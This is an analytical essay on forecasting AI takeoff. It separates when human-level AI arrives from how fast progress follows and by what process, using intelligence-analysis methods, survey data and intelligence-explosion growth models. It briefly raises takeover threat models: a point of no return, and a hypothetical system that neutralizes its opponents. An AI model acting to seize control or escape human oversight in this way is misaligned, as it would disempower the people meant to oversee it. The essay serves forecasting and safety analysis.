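# Separating disagreements about when AI takeoff comes from disagreements about what kind of change it is

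## What the takeoff debate is and what intelligence analysts bring to it

The takeoff debate is about what will happen as artificial intelligence reaches and then surpasses human ability. Researchers, economists and forecasters disagree about the date, and about whether AI will change the world in roughly the way that electricity and computers did or by some process without precedent. People often argue about both at once. One person says "AGI by 2030", meaning that within a few years machines will do most work as well as people can. Another answers that AI is a normal technology. These claims may not contradict each other, because the forecaster has given a date for an ability, while the skeptic has described how inventions spread without giving a date.

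Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner version of the example in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research institute RAND that language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked. A computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. Both can be right, because the computer scientist is predicting when a system with the ability will first exist, probably inside the company that built it, while the economist is predicting when its effects will reach jobs and productivity. In between, firms have to build the system into products and daily work, which can take a long time. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. The same lag may not hold for AI, because software can spread much faster than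 wiring (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months).

Sometimes, though, the same two sentences do reflect a real disagreement. Suppose the forecaster also believes AGI would remake the economy within a year or two of arriving, because the machines would solve the problems that usually slow adoption. Then the forecaster and the skeptic would still disagree even if they settled on a date. Sarma and colleagues think differing definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement about AGI, but by no means all of it. People with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, still come to very different conclusions.

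### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has many definitions. Sarma and colleagues mostly use the term for a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, regardless of what it can do in a laboratory. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of thinking. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who expect a short takeoff usually have in mind recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which are then better at that research.

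Small changes in what is being forecast can move the predicted date by decades. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Those dates are old now, and by early 2026 prediction markets put AGI in the 2030s. The 69-year gap still matters because many readers would see the two targets as nearly the same.

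The word "takeoff" also causes confusion. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, separates timelines (when transformative AI arrives) from takeoff speeds (what happens after that). But two sentences earlier, it defines takeoff speed by how quickly AI becomes dramatically more powerful than it is today. That definition measures from today, so it includes the time before transformative AI arrives. People mix up the two in argument as well. They also use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably, although a takeoff can be fast without jumps or slow with them.

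### The debate since the 1960s

The debate goes back to the mid-1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine smarter than any person would be able to design still smarter machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the idea on a blog. Yudkowsky thought a single project might improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, while Hanson expected the gains to come from many contributors and spread among them. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that weaker AI would already have changed the world a great deal before the strongest kind arrived. He called a takeoff "slow" if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, which would still be extremely fast by historical standards. Two essays with opposing views appeared within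 two weeks of each other in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and its abilities rise very quickly. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Later that year Kokotajlo moved his own date from about 2027 to about 2030, but this did not by itself bring him closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the process. Over a longer period, forecasts have moved toward earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

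### Intelligence estimates and structured techniques

Intelligence analysts have long written about questions on which the evidence is thin and experts disagree. An intelligence estimate is a judgment about something the agencies cannot look up, such as whether a foreign government is building a weapon and how long that will take. In the United States, a National Intelligence Estimate summarizes the views of the intelligence agencies, which do not always agree.

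Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped run the Board of National Estimates from 1950 to 1967, pictured an estimate as a pyramid, with a broad base of facts, sides made of assumptions and the most likely future at the top. Kent wanted analysts to commit to a judgment. He wrote little about how they could get around the limits of their own minds, as the CIA veteran Jack Davis recalls in the introduction to Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer's book addresses that problem. It collects articles he wrote for the CIA's analysts between 1978 and 1986, based on psychological research into how people judge from incomplete and ambiguous information.

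In the foreword, Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, describes how competent analysts get a forecast wrong. They know their subject, start from plausible premises, reason correctly and agree almost unanimously, but their conclusion is completely wrong because one of the premises was false. New information often doesn't correct the error, since they interpret it through the model they already have. Expertise doesn't prevent this, and it can make the problem worse by adding confidence. There is no obvious reason AI forecasting would be an exception. When Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 past predictions about AI timelines, they could not tell the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts.

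The Iraq case did the most to change American practice. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild the program since 1991. A presidential commission investigated the failure, and its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, describes the analysts' reasoning in unusual detail. The commission did not blame analysts for suspecting Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and hidden its programs before. But the suspicion hardened into a presumption. Analysts began to ask for proof that Iraq had no weapons, and some read contrary reports as further evidence of concealment, so almost nothing could disprove their theory.

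The agencies disagreed largely over some high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. They all agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges for enriching uranium. The CIA took the tubes as compelling evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The Department of Energy, the government's main center of nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were probably for rockets but agreed on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding the program. The State Department's analysts rejected both the CIA's reading of the tubes and the conclusion about the program. The CIA and the Department of Energy therefore reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Many CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts had also treated agreement that the tubes could be used in centrifuges as evidence that Iraq intended to use them that way. It is easy to make a similar mistake with AI by moving from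 "AI could automate research" to "AI will" without noticing.

The Iraq judgments also raised a problem about dates similar to the one about takeoff. In 1997 the agencies' joint committee on nuclear intelligence reaffirmed that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce the fissile material for a weapon. *Case Study* recounts that the committee could not say whether that period had already begun, so the agencies agreed on how long the process would take but could not say when it would end. With AI, two people can agree on how long it will take to get from human-level systems to superintelligence and still differ by decades over when that transition will begin.

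A 2004 reform law required the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for the quality of finished analysis. The agencies have had common standards since 2007 and have revised them twice, most recently in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the intelligence community's website. After Iraq, they also made much more use of structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's assumptions, hypotheses and use of evidence visible. An analyst might list the assumptions behind a conclusion and question each one, compare the same evidence against several rival hypotheses, or name in advance the events that would favour one hypothesis over another. Some of these techniques are older, and Heuer's book has a chapter on comparing hypotheses.

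The best-known manual is the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, whose public edition came out in 2009. Some version of it was already in use by 2008, when the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote a companion volume, also called *A Tradecraft Primer*. The CIA says the techniques help analysts deal with complex world events, incomplete and ambiguous information, and the limits of the human mind. The takeoff debate has all of these difficulties and even some secrecy, since AI companies keep private the best data on how much AI contributes to their own research.

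There is a sensible argument for borrowing these techniques, but less evidence that they work than their popularity might suggest. For *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers, analysts and methodologists in 2014 and found that none of the interviewees' agencies routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. The few relevant experiments had given mixed results, and many analysts complained that the procedures took too long.

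### Why the two questions need separate answers

Sarma and colleagues want something similar for AI forecasting. They recommend that funders support work on structured disagreement, because officials need to know whether experts differ over facts, theoretical models or values. In wargames that RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

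If two advisers disagree only about the date, trends can help them, such as the growth of computing power or the length of the tasks that AI systems finish on their own. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The advisers then mostly have to settle how soon to start and how much to spend early. Advisers who disagree about the process need other evidence, above all about how much AI research is being done by AI systems and whether the research goes faster as a result. It might not go faster, because more automation could be needed just to keep up the present pace.

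How a government should prepare also depends on the kind of change. A government might plan to wait for job losses to appear in the statistics before it expands unemployment insurance and retraining. Sarma and colleagues think labor policy can respond to observed effects in this way if the disruption takes years and the government has built the programs beforehand. If AI suddenly took over a large share of office work, even good programs might fail, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time. A government that waits is therefore counting on a gradual change, whether it expects that change in 2030 or in 2050.

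Safety measures depend on what AI models can do and how quickly they improve. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so officials need to examine it before release, however slowly AI spreads through the economy. Developers who discover a trick that gets a chatbot to ignore its rules can now fix the fault in the next model. *Takeoff* points out that in a fast takeoff they might get only one chance.

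When AI takeoff happens may not be wholly separate from how it happens. Once AI systems take over a large part of AI research, later milestones probably come sooner and the way progress happens has also changed, so the same observation can bear on both questions. Can the techniques that intelligence analysts use on contested judgments separate disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive from disagreement about whether its arrival breaks with the way technology has developed so far? How much of the dispute stays entangled after they have tried?

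## Four questions: when, how fast, how smoothly and by what process

"When" is a fairly exact question once people have agreed on a threshold, but "what kind of change" is much less exact because people use it to ask different things. They may be asking how long the change will take, whether it will come in a jump, or whether something new will be driving progress, and these questions can have different answers.

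Let C(t) be the ability of the best AI system in existence at time t, on some numerical scale. A single scale is a big simplification, because a system can be far better than people at one task and much worse at another, and Sarma and colleagues think this unevenness may last. Still, one curve is enough to define four quantities:

- Timing is the date on which C first reaches a stated threshold a. Call it T(a).
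- Duration is the time from one threshold to a higher one, T(b) − T(a). If a is human-level ability and b is superintelligence, this is the takeoff duration.
- Discontinuity is the size of a jump above the earlier trend, in years of past progress.
- Kind concerns the process behind the curve. A difference in kind is a change in the rule that determines how fast C grows.

The measure of discontinuity comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. AI Impacts is a research group that searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, hoping to learn how likely one is in AI. It divides the progress since the last data point by the past yearly rate, and then subtracts the years that actually went by:

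discontinuity = (new level − last level) ÷ (past progress per year) − (years since the last level)

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least 10 years substantial and one of at least 100 years large. Because the measure subtracts the time that passed, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress at once has a discontinuity of zero.

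The kind of change has no such unit. The difference in kind that matters most in the takeoff debate is whether the growth of C depends on C itself. As long as people do the research, growth depends on the number of researchers and their money and computing power. If AI systems take over the research, it also depends on C.

### Four trajectories with the same arrival date

The following trajectories are invented. Human-level ability is 100 points and superintelligence is 300. In every case ability has been rising by 10 points a year and reaches 100 at the start of 2032.

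On the steady trajectory, people keep doing the research and progress continues at 10 points a year. On the jump trajectory, people also keep doing the research, but one of them makes a lucky discovery that leads to a system at 250 points at the start of 2033. Progress then returns to 10 points a year. On the feedback trajectory, AI systems take over the research in 2032, and better systems do it faster, so ability grows at a yearly rate of 10 percent of its current level. On the treadmill trajectory, AI systems also take over the research, but new ideas become harder to find exactly as fast as the systems improve, so ability keeps rising by 10 points a year.

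| Trajectory | Reaches 300 points | Duration | Discontinuity | Difference in kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | start of 2052 | 20 years | none | no |
| Jump | start of 2038 | 6 years | 14 years | no |
| Feedback | end of 2042 | 11 years | none | yes |
| Treadmill | start of 2052 | 20 years | none | yes |

People can agree on when human-level AI will arrive and still be 14 years apart on when superintelligence will, only because they disagree about how long it takes to get from one to the other. A forecast such as "superintelligence by 2040" therefore combines a claim about when human-level AI arrives with a claim about how long the transition takes, and someone who rejects the forecast may be rejecting either.

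The feedback trajectory has no visible bend in 2032, because 10 percent of 100 points is the same 10 points a year as before. Somebody watching the curve would need several years to notice the change. The treadmill's curve never differs from the steady one. The only difference is that if companies stopped using AI for research, progress would slow sharply on the treadmill but continue unchanged on the steady trajectory. A chart of abilities therefore can't settle a dispute about what kind of change is happening by itself. Somebody also has to find out who or what is doing the research, and how much slower it would go without AI.

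### Bostrom's clock and Christiano's economy

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, which is duration in the terms above. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Bostrom thought a slow takeoff should be fairly safe because people would have time to coordinate and solve the technical problems.

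Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, instead defined takeoff speed by economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas at 3 percent it takes about 23 years. The definition mentions neither human-level AI nor superintelligence. It is closest to a test of smoothness, since it depends on whether the economy grows very fast before it grows extremely fast. It also has a gap, because a takeoff in which output never doubles within a year is neither slow nor fast.

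*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020) examines whether the world economy had ever sped up more abruptly than Christiano's slow takeoff allows. It finds one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years without ever having doubled in 4,000, and a probable one in the six thousand years before that, around the beginning of agriculture. The figures for those periods are sparse. The industrial revolution was not such a case. By this standard, a fast takeoff would be more abrupt than anything in the last five thousand years.

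A takeoff can be fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. Suppose AI systems somewhat below human level spread through the economy from 2028, and world output doubles by 2032. In 2033 a company builds a human-level system that becomes superintelligent in two days, and output doubles again during 2034. A takeoff can also be slow by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2030 and superintelligence in 2050, but governments keep both out of most industries until 2051. The economy grows at 3 percent a year until then and doubles in the following year.

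*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using economic output to measure either one. It argues that growth is an effect of AI's abilities and may come years later, while its main concern is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. In one of its scenarios, a government requisitions the country's large computing centers and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The system is too expensive to change the economy much but clever enough to neutralize its opponents. Output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one, although the outcome was decided long before.

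The essay also points out that European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but the growth of world output really picked up only around 1850. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700 and gave figures for Britain, whose population had grown by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, fast for the time. The essay's writer conceded that the industrial revolution supported the argument less than it had seemed to. I think this leaves only a possibility that output lags behind the events that matter, and nobody knows by how much.

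A smooth rise in AI's abilities can also produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's measure, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. A reply there, evidently by Christiano, uses a simple model in which total output is people's output plus AI's, and AI's output grows along a smooth exponential. Set people's output at 1 and let AI's output triple every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI also produces 1, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, AI's output rose from almost nothing to 1, so the total roughly doubled, and with a little growth in people's output the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI's output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces half as much as people do. The total has then grown by only about half in four years, so the takeoff is fast.

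The reply raised the estimated chance of a fast takeoff, by this definition, from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. It also gave reasons to expect a slower takeoff, such as the time it takes to build computers and the fact that people and machines often produce more together than separately. It conceded that the answer could depend on how one values AI research relative to other kinds of thinking when measuring total output.

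### Ability, use and social change

C(t) describes the best system in existence, which may be running only on its developer's computers. Sarma and colleagues distinguish two later stages, deployment in everyday products and work and then measurable social transformation. Each stage has its own curve, and all four questions apply to every curve. The dates may be hard to establish even for ability, because a controlled test can show that a system does a narrow task well but may not show how it would do in the world. The gaps between the curves could also change, since a capable enough system might help with its own deployment.

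The $10,000-an-hour system would be a jump in the laboratory that affected the economy slowly. Companies can also turn steady progress in the laboratory into a jump for users. Suppose a developer improves its systems by 10 points a year, releases nothing for five years and then releases the latest one. Users see a jump of 50 points. By AI Impacts' formula the discontinuity is zero, because 50 points are five years of progress and five years have passed. The formula measures departures from a trend, but progress that is exactly on trend can still surprise people who couldn't see it coming, such as an official who has to write rules for the new system.

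Whether a historical invention was discontinuous also depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the first nuclear weapons about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive, but finds no clear progress in energy per dollar. Penicillin produced no discontinuity of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis. Anyone who asks whether AI will be discontinuous therefore has to specify the measure.

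### The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey

The 2023 survey's two dates, 2047 and 2116, came from questions that differed less than the gap suggests. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) asked some of their 2,778 respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than humans.

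Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the lag between ability and deployment shouldn't explain the gap, although Sarma and colleagues describe the 2116 figure as including economic deployment. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation, or be close. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap but suspect the wording. Respondents to the occupations question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made automation seem harder. Only the tasks question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have had adoption in mind despite the instruction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same pattern in the earlier 2016 survey.

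An even smaller change of wording also moved the date. Researchers asked for the year by which machine intelligence had a given chance of arriving put the 50% point 17 years away. Those asked for the chance that it would arrive by a given year put that point 34 years away. A disagreement of 15 or 20 years between two forecasters may therefore reflect only a difference in how the question was worded.

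The survey also offers some evidence that researchers treat timing and duration as separate questions. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of reaching that level stayed at 10 percent, the same as in 2016, and the median chance of explosive technological progress within those two years stayed at 20 percent. Each median comes from about 300 people, and individual views could have shifted in opposite directions without changing it.

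### Smooth curves and the choice of trend

On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose that AI takes over research in 2032, as on the feedback trajectory, but that growth now depends on the square of ability. Growth is still 10 points a year when ability is 100, but it rises to 40 at 200 and 90 at 300. Ability reaches 300 after six years and eight months, not much later than on the jump trajectory. The formula goes to infinity after ten years, though in any real system something would run out first. The curve has no jump, even though the rule that determines growth has changed completely.

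This curve can still contain a discontinuity under AI Impacts' formula. Between the start of 2040 and the start of 2041, ability goes from 500 to 1,000 points. An analyst who measured once a year and kept the old trend of 10 points a year would record a discontinuity of 49 years. AI Impacts reduces the problem by reconsidering the trend at each data point and starting a new one after two jumps in a row, but this takes judgment, which can greatly affect the result. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if one expects exponential growth, but 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on the measure of size, if one expects hyperbolic growth.

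Land speed records show a change of pace without much of a jump. Soon after the first jet-propelled car, progress went from 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164. Yet when AI Impacts treats the records as a single linear trend, it finds no discontinuity of more than ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. When it divides them into several trends, it finds four discontinuities, of 12 to 25 years. Whether jet engines brought a jump therefore depends on how one draws the trend, even though the change of engine is a fact either way.

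AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found a substantial discontinuity in 20 of them. Ten events caused a large discontinuity that clearly broke with the trend. The group had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so discontinuities are probably less common in general. The ratings of the best chess programs, one of its few trends in AI, had no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018.

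### Abilities that appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability "emergent" if small language models lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. If real, emergent abilities would be good evidence that smooth growth in computing power can produce jumps in ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the models.

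If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit sum right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries. At 90 percent per digit it succeeds about 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent about 90 percent of the time. A model that gets steadily better at individual digits can therefore seem to learn addition abruptly if only whole answers are scored. According to Quanta Magazine, the three researchers found this kind of steady improvement in models' answers to addition problems.

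Not every sudden ability disappears this way. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 language models and compared their test scores with their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the models scored about 25 percent, no better than guessing, until their loss fell to around 2.2. The same threshold appeared in a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the right answer. Another continuous measure started to improve earlier, although Du and colleagues say that this doesn't always mean a model is getting better at the task. The scores also rose gradually after the threshold, so the curve has more of a bend than a jump.

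*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) has stronger evidence that some of the suddenness is real. Models trained on addition from different random starting points fell into separate clusters, even when scored on a continuous measure of error. The question was still open as of October 2026, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as contested.

None of these experiments measures discontinuity in the sense that matters for takeoff, because they plot ability against a model's size or loss, while AI Impacts' formula requires data on progress over time. If ability rises sharply at a certain model size, the rise is sudden in time only if developers pass that size quickly. The formula also can't be used for a model that has been guessing, because it divides by past progress, which is zero.

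Which score to use depends on what one wants to know. An accountant has no use for a total with one wrong digit, so it is right to mark whole answers for the accountant, and the jump is real. A researcher who wants to predict the next model should score each digit separately. *takes on takeoff* suggests that people list the reasons they care about discontinuity instead of arguing over the word. The main reason it gives is that safety methods that work before a jump may stop working after it. A jump in accuracy on sums hardly matters for that reason, but a sudden change in how a model pursues goals would matter very much.

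### Why "slow takeoff" misleads

A slow takeoff, as Christiano defines it, may bring superintelligence sooner than a sharp one, though many people take the term to mean that powerful AI is a long way off. Suppose that, without help from AI, researchers would need 20 years from the start of 2027 to build superintelligence. In a sharp takeoff, they get no useful help until the very end, and superintelligence arrives in 2047. In a smooth takeoff, AI doubles the pace of research after five years and raises it to five times the original pace after ten. By the start of 2037 the researchers have done 15 years' worth of work. They do the remaining five years' worth in one year, and superintelligence arrives in 2038.

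A commenter raised this point about the chart in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which showed sharp and smooth takeoffs reaching the same level at the same time. The essay tries to reconstruct the thinking of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who sorted the possibilities into short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. Altman thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were safest, partly because an early date made a slow takeoff more likely. That argument depends on timing and speed being separate. But Altman usually wrote only "slow", and the essay's reading of this as "slow and continuous" is a guess.

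People in the debate have proposed replacements such as "smooth" and "sharp", "soft" and "hard", or "continuous" and "discontinuous". These avoid the confusion with dates but can obscure how long takeoff lasts. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point is only slightly higher than its neighbor. Tom Davidson, whose model it discusses, expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to be significantly superhuman within another year. Many people would call that both smooth and fast. Naming the two thresholds and giving the number of years between them is clearer.

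### Another way of dividing the question

One published analysis divides the disagreement over "fast or slow takeoff" into four cruxes, meaning questions on which the parties disagree and whose answers would change their conclusions. The first is whether a feedback loop will make AI's abilities grow roughly hyperbolically. The second is whether there will be a jump around human-level AI even without self-improvement. The third is how fast the economy will grow once human-level AI has matured. The fourth is whether many comparable systems will have these abilities, or only a few.

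The question about the feedback loop concerns the kind of change, and the question about the jump concerns discontinuity. The question about the economy concerns speed, but the speed of social transformation rather than of gains in ability. The map leaves out timing, which makes sense because it covers only takeoff, but it therefore can't show whether two people who disagree about feedback also disagree about dates. It also has no separate question about the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, which follows largely from the answers about feedback and jumps.

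The map does include how widely AI capabilities are spread among companies, which C(t) leaves out. C(t) tracks only the best system, so the curve is the same whether one company has that system or fifty companies have something nearly as good. That difference could decide who holds power afterward, and much of the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson was about it. The map also treats its cruxes as connected, so a person's view on one should change what they expect on the others. For example, a feedback loop strong enough to make abilities grow hyperbolically would probably speed up the economy too, and if it began before human-level AI, it would make human-level AI arrive sooner.

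## How timing and kind depend on each other

A feedback loop that begins before human-level AI changes both how progress happens and when human-level AI arrives. Someone who believes in a strong loop will usually expect human-level AI earlier than someone who doesn't, so it can be hard to tell whether the two are arguing about the loop or about the timing.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a standard equation for how research turns into progress, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI. Let S be the level of AI software. If S doubles, a system can do the same work with half the computing power. Let R be the amount of research effort. Then

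growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 1, the same research effort produces half as much growth each time software doubles.

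As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, R depends on S, because a company with software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. So R = k × S for some constant k, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = c × k^λ × S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. If the two are equal, the percentage growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though AI systems are doing all the research. The treadmill in the earlier example is the case where λ equals β, provided every 10 points of ability represent the same percentage improvement in software.

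Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Suppose the first doubling after AI takes over the research lasts 12 months:

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times | about 40 months |
| 0 | the same | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times | about 20 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. Two people who agree on the day when AI takes over the research can still be almost 17 years apart on when software reaches that level, only because they disagree about λ and β. With a difference of 0.5 between λ and β, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them take about 41 months in total.

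Chan and colleagues take their values for λ and β from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated them from the history of three subfields of AI. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which means each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, progress will be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

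These values are very uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90 percent range for the ratio of λ to β includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains that Ho and Whitfill credit to research may come from bigger computers. On the other hand, most such estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise the ratio. A λ of 1.40 is also strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that doing so less than doubles the speed. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, growth would hardly speed up or slow down, although re-estimating β with λ held at 1 might change it.

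The equation also leaves out computing power and data. Researchers test ideas by running experiments. If those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the experiments have to grow that much.

### What happens before infinity

Infinitely many doublings in 41 months would mean infinitely good software. Chan and colleagues treat this as the point where the equation stops working. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which builds on their model, gives an example of how such predictions turn out. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population, and it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed decades before that date.

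In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that the equation makes it too easy for AI's ability to reach infinity, because it assumes that every small gain in software speeds up research immediately. In practice, AI systems have to finish building a better successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. He proves that AI's ability can reach infinity by a given date only if the generation times add up to a finite number and the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

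A finite number of rounds can't produce an infinite result, however much each one adds, so infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time. That requires them to get shorter quickly. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on shrink too slowly and together take forever. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, starting with one year, they take two years in total. Ord's example of a loop whose rounds would shrink quickly enough comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI would take over the work of making computers faster. If computers doubled in speed after two years, the AI researchers running on them would also be twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and the speed would become infinite after four years.

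Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could get close to zero. Some loops are short, such as an AI agent rewriting the program that manages its own work, but they improve only a small part of the system, and the possible improvements soon run out. Training a new model can take three months or more. In the 41-month example, the fifth doubling takes three months. If each round of the loop produces one doubling and no round can be shorter than that, software will keep doubling every three months from then on, or growing sixteenfold every year, instead of reaching infinity about seven months later. Bigger gains in each round would make growth faster, but it would never become infinite.

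The growth rate might therefore rise from a human pace to a machine pace, stay there for some time and then fall as AI approaches some limit. During the middle period the curve would again look like a steady exponential, although people would no longer be doing the research. Ord points out that AI that made research ten times as fast would produce a decade's worth of progress every year, even if the shape of the curve didn't change. Almost everything that people fear from a singularity could therefore happen without one, in the mathematical sense of a curve that goes to infinity.

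Measurements of the loop can't show in advance how far it will go. Suppose an AI system improves by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after that. Growth is speeding up, but even if the pattern continued forever, the system's capability would still be finite at every date. Whether growth is speeding up can also depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the usual rating scale, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Forecasters have to agree on a scale before they can compare their views on the loop.

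### How the loop moves the first date

AI systems can speed up research by doing only part of it. If they can do half of the tasks and keep up with the people doing the other half, people can put all their time into the remaining tasks, and research output at least doubles. With a fifth of the tasks automated, output rises by at least a quarter, and with three quarters automated, it at least quadruples. This speedup can happen before human-level AI exists, so it brings human-level AI closer. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI systems automate more than half of AI research to a substantial degree, people who expect AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions. An observation about how progress happens would then change a forecast of when AGI arrives.

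These figures for partial automation come from Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, the most detailed early attempt to calculate the effect. Its dates are outdated, but it shows well how timing and kind are connected. Takeoff in Davidson's model runs from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson measures the distance between the two as a ratio of "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute.

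If companies only demonstrated their AI systems and never put them to work, rising investment would cover that distance in about 12 years. If AI systems helped with research on software and chips and with the rest of the economy, it would take about 5 years. Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median takeoff was about 3 years, with a one-in-ten chance of less than 10 months and a one-in-ten chance of more than 12 years.

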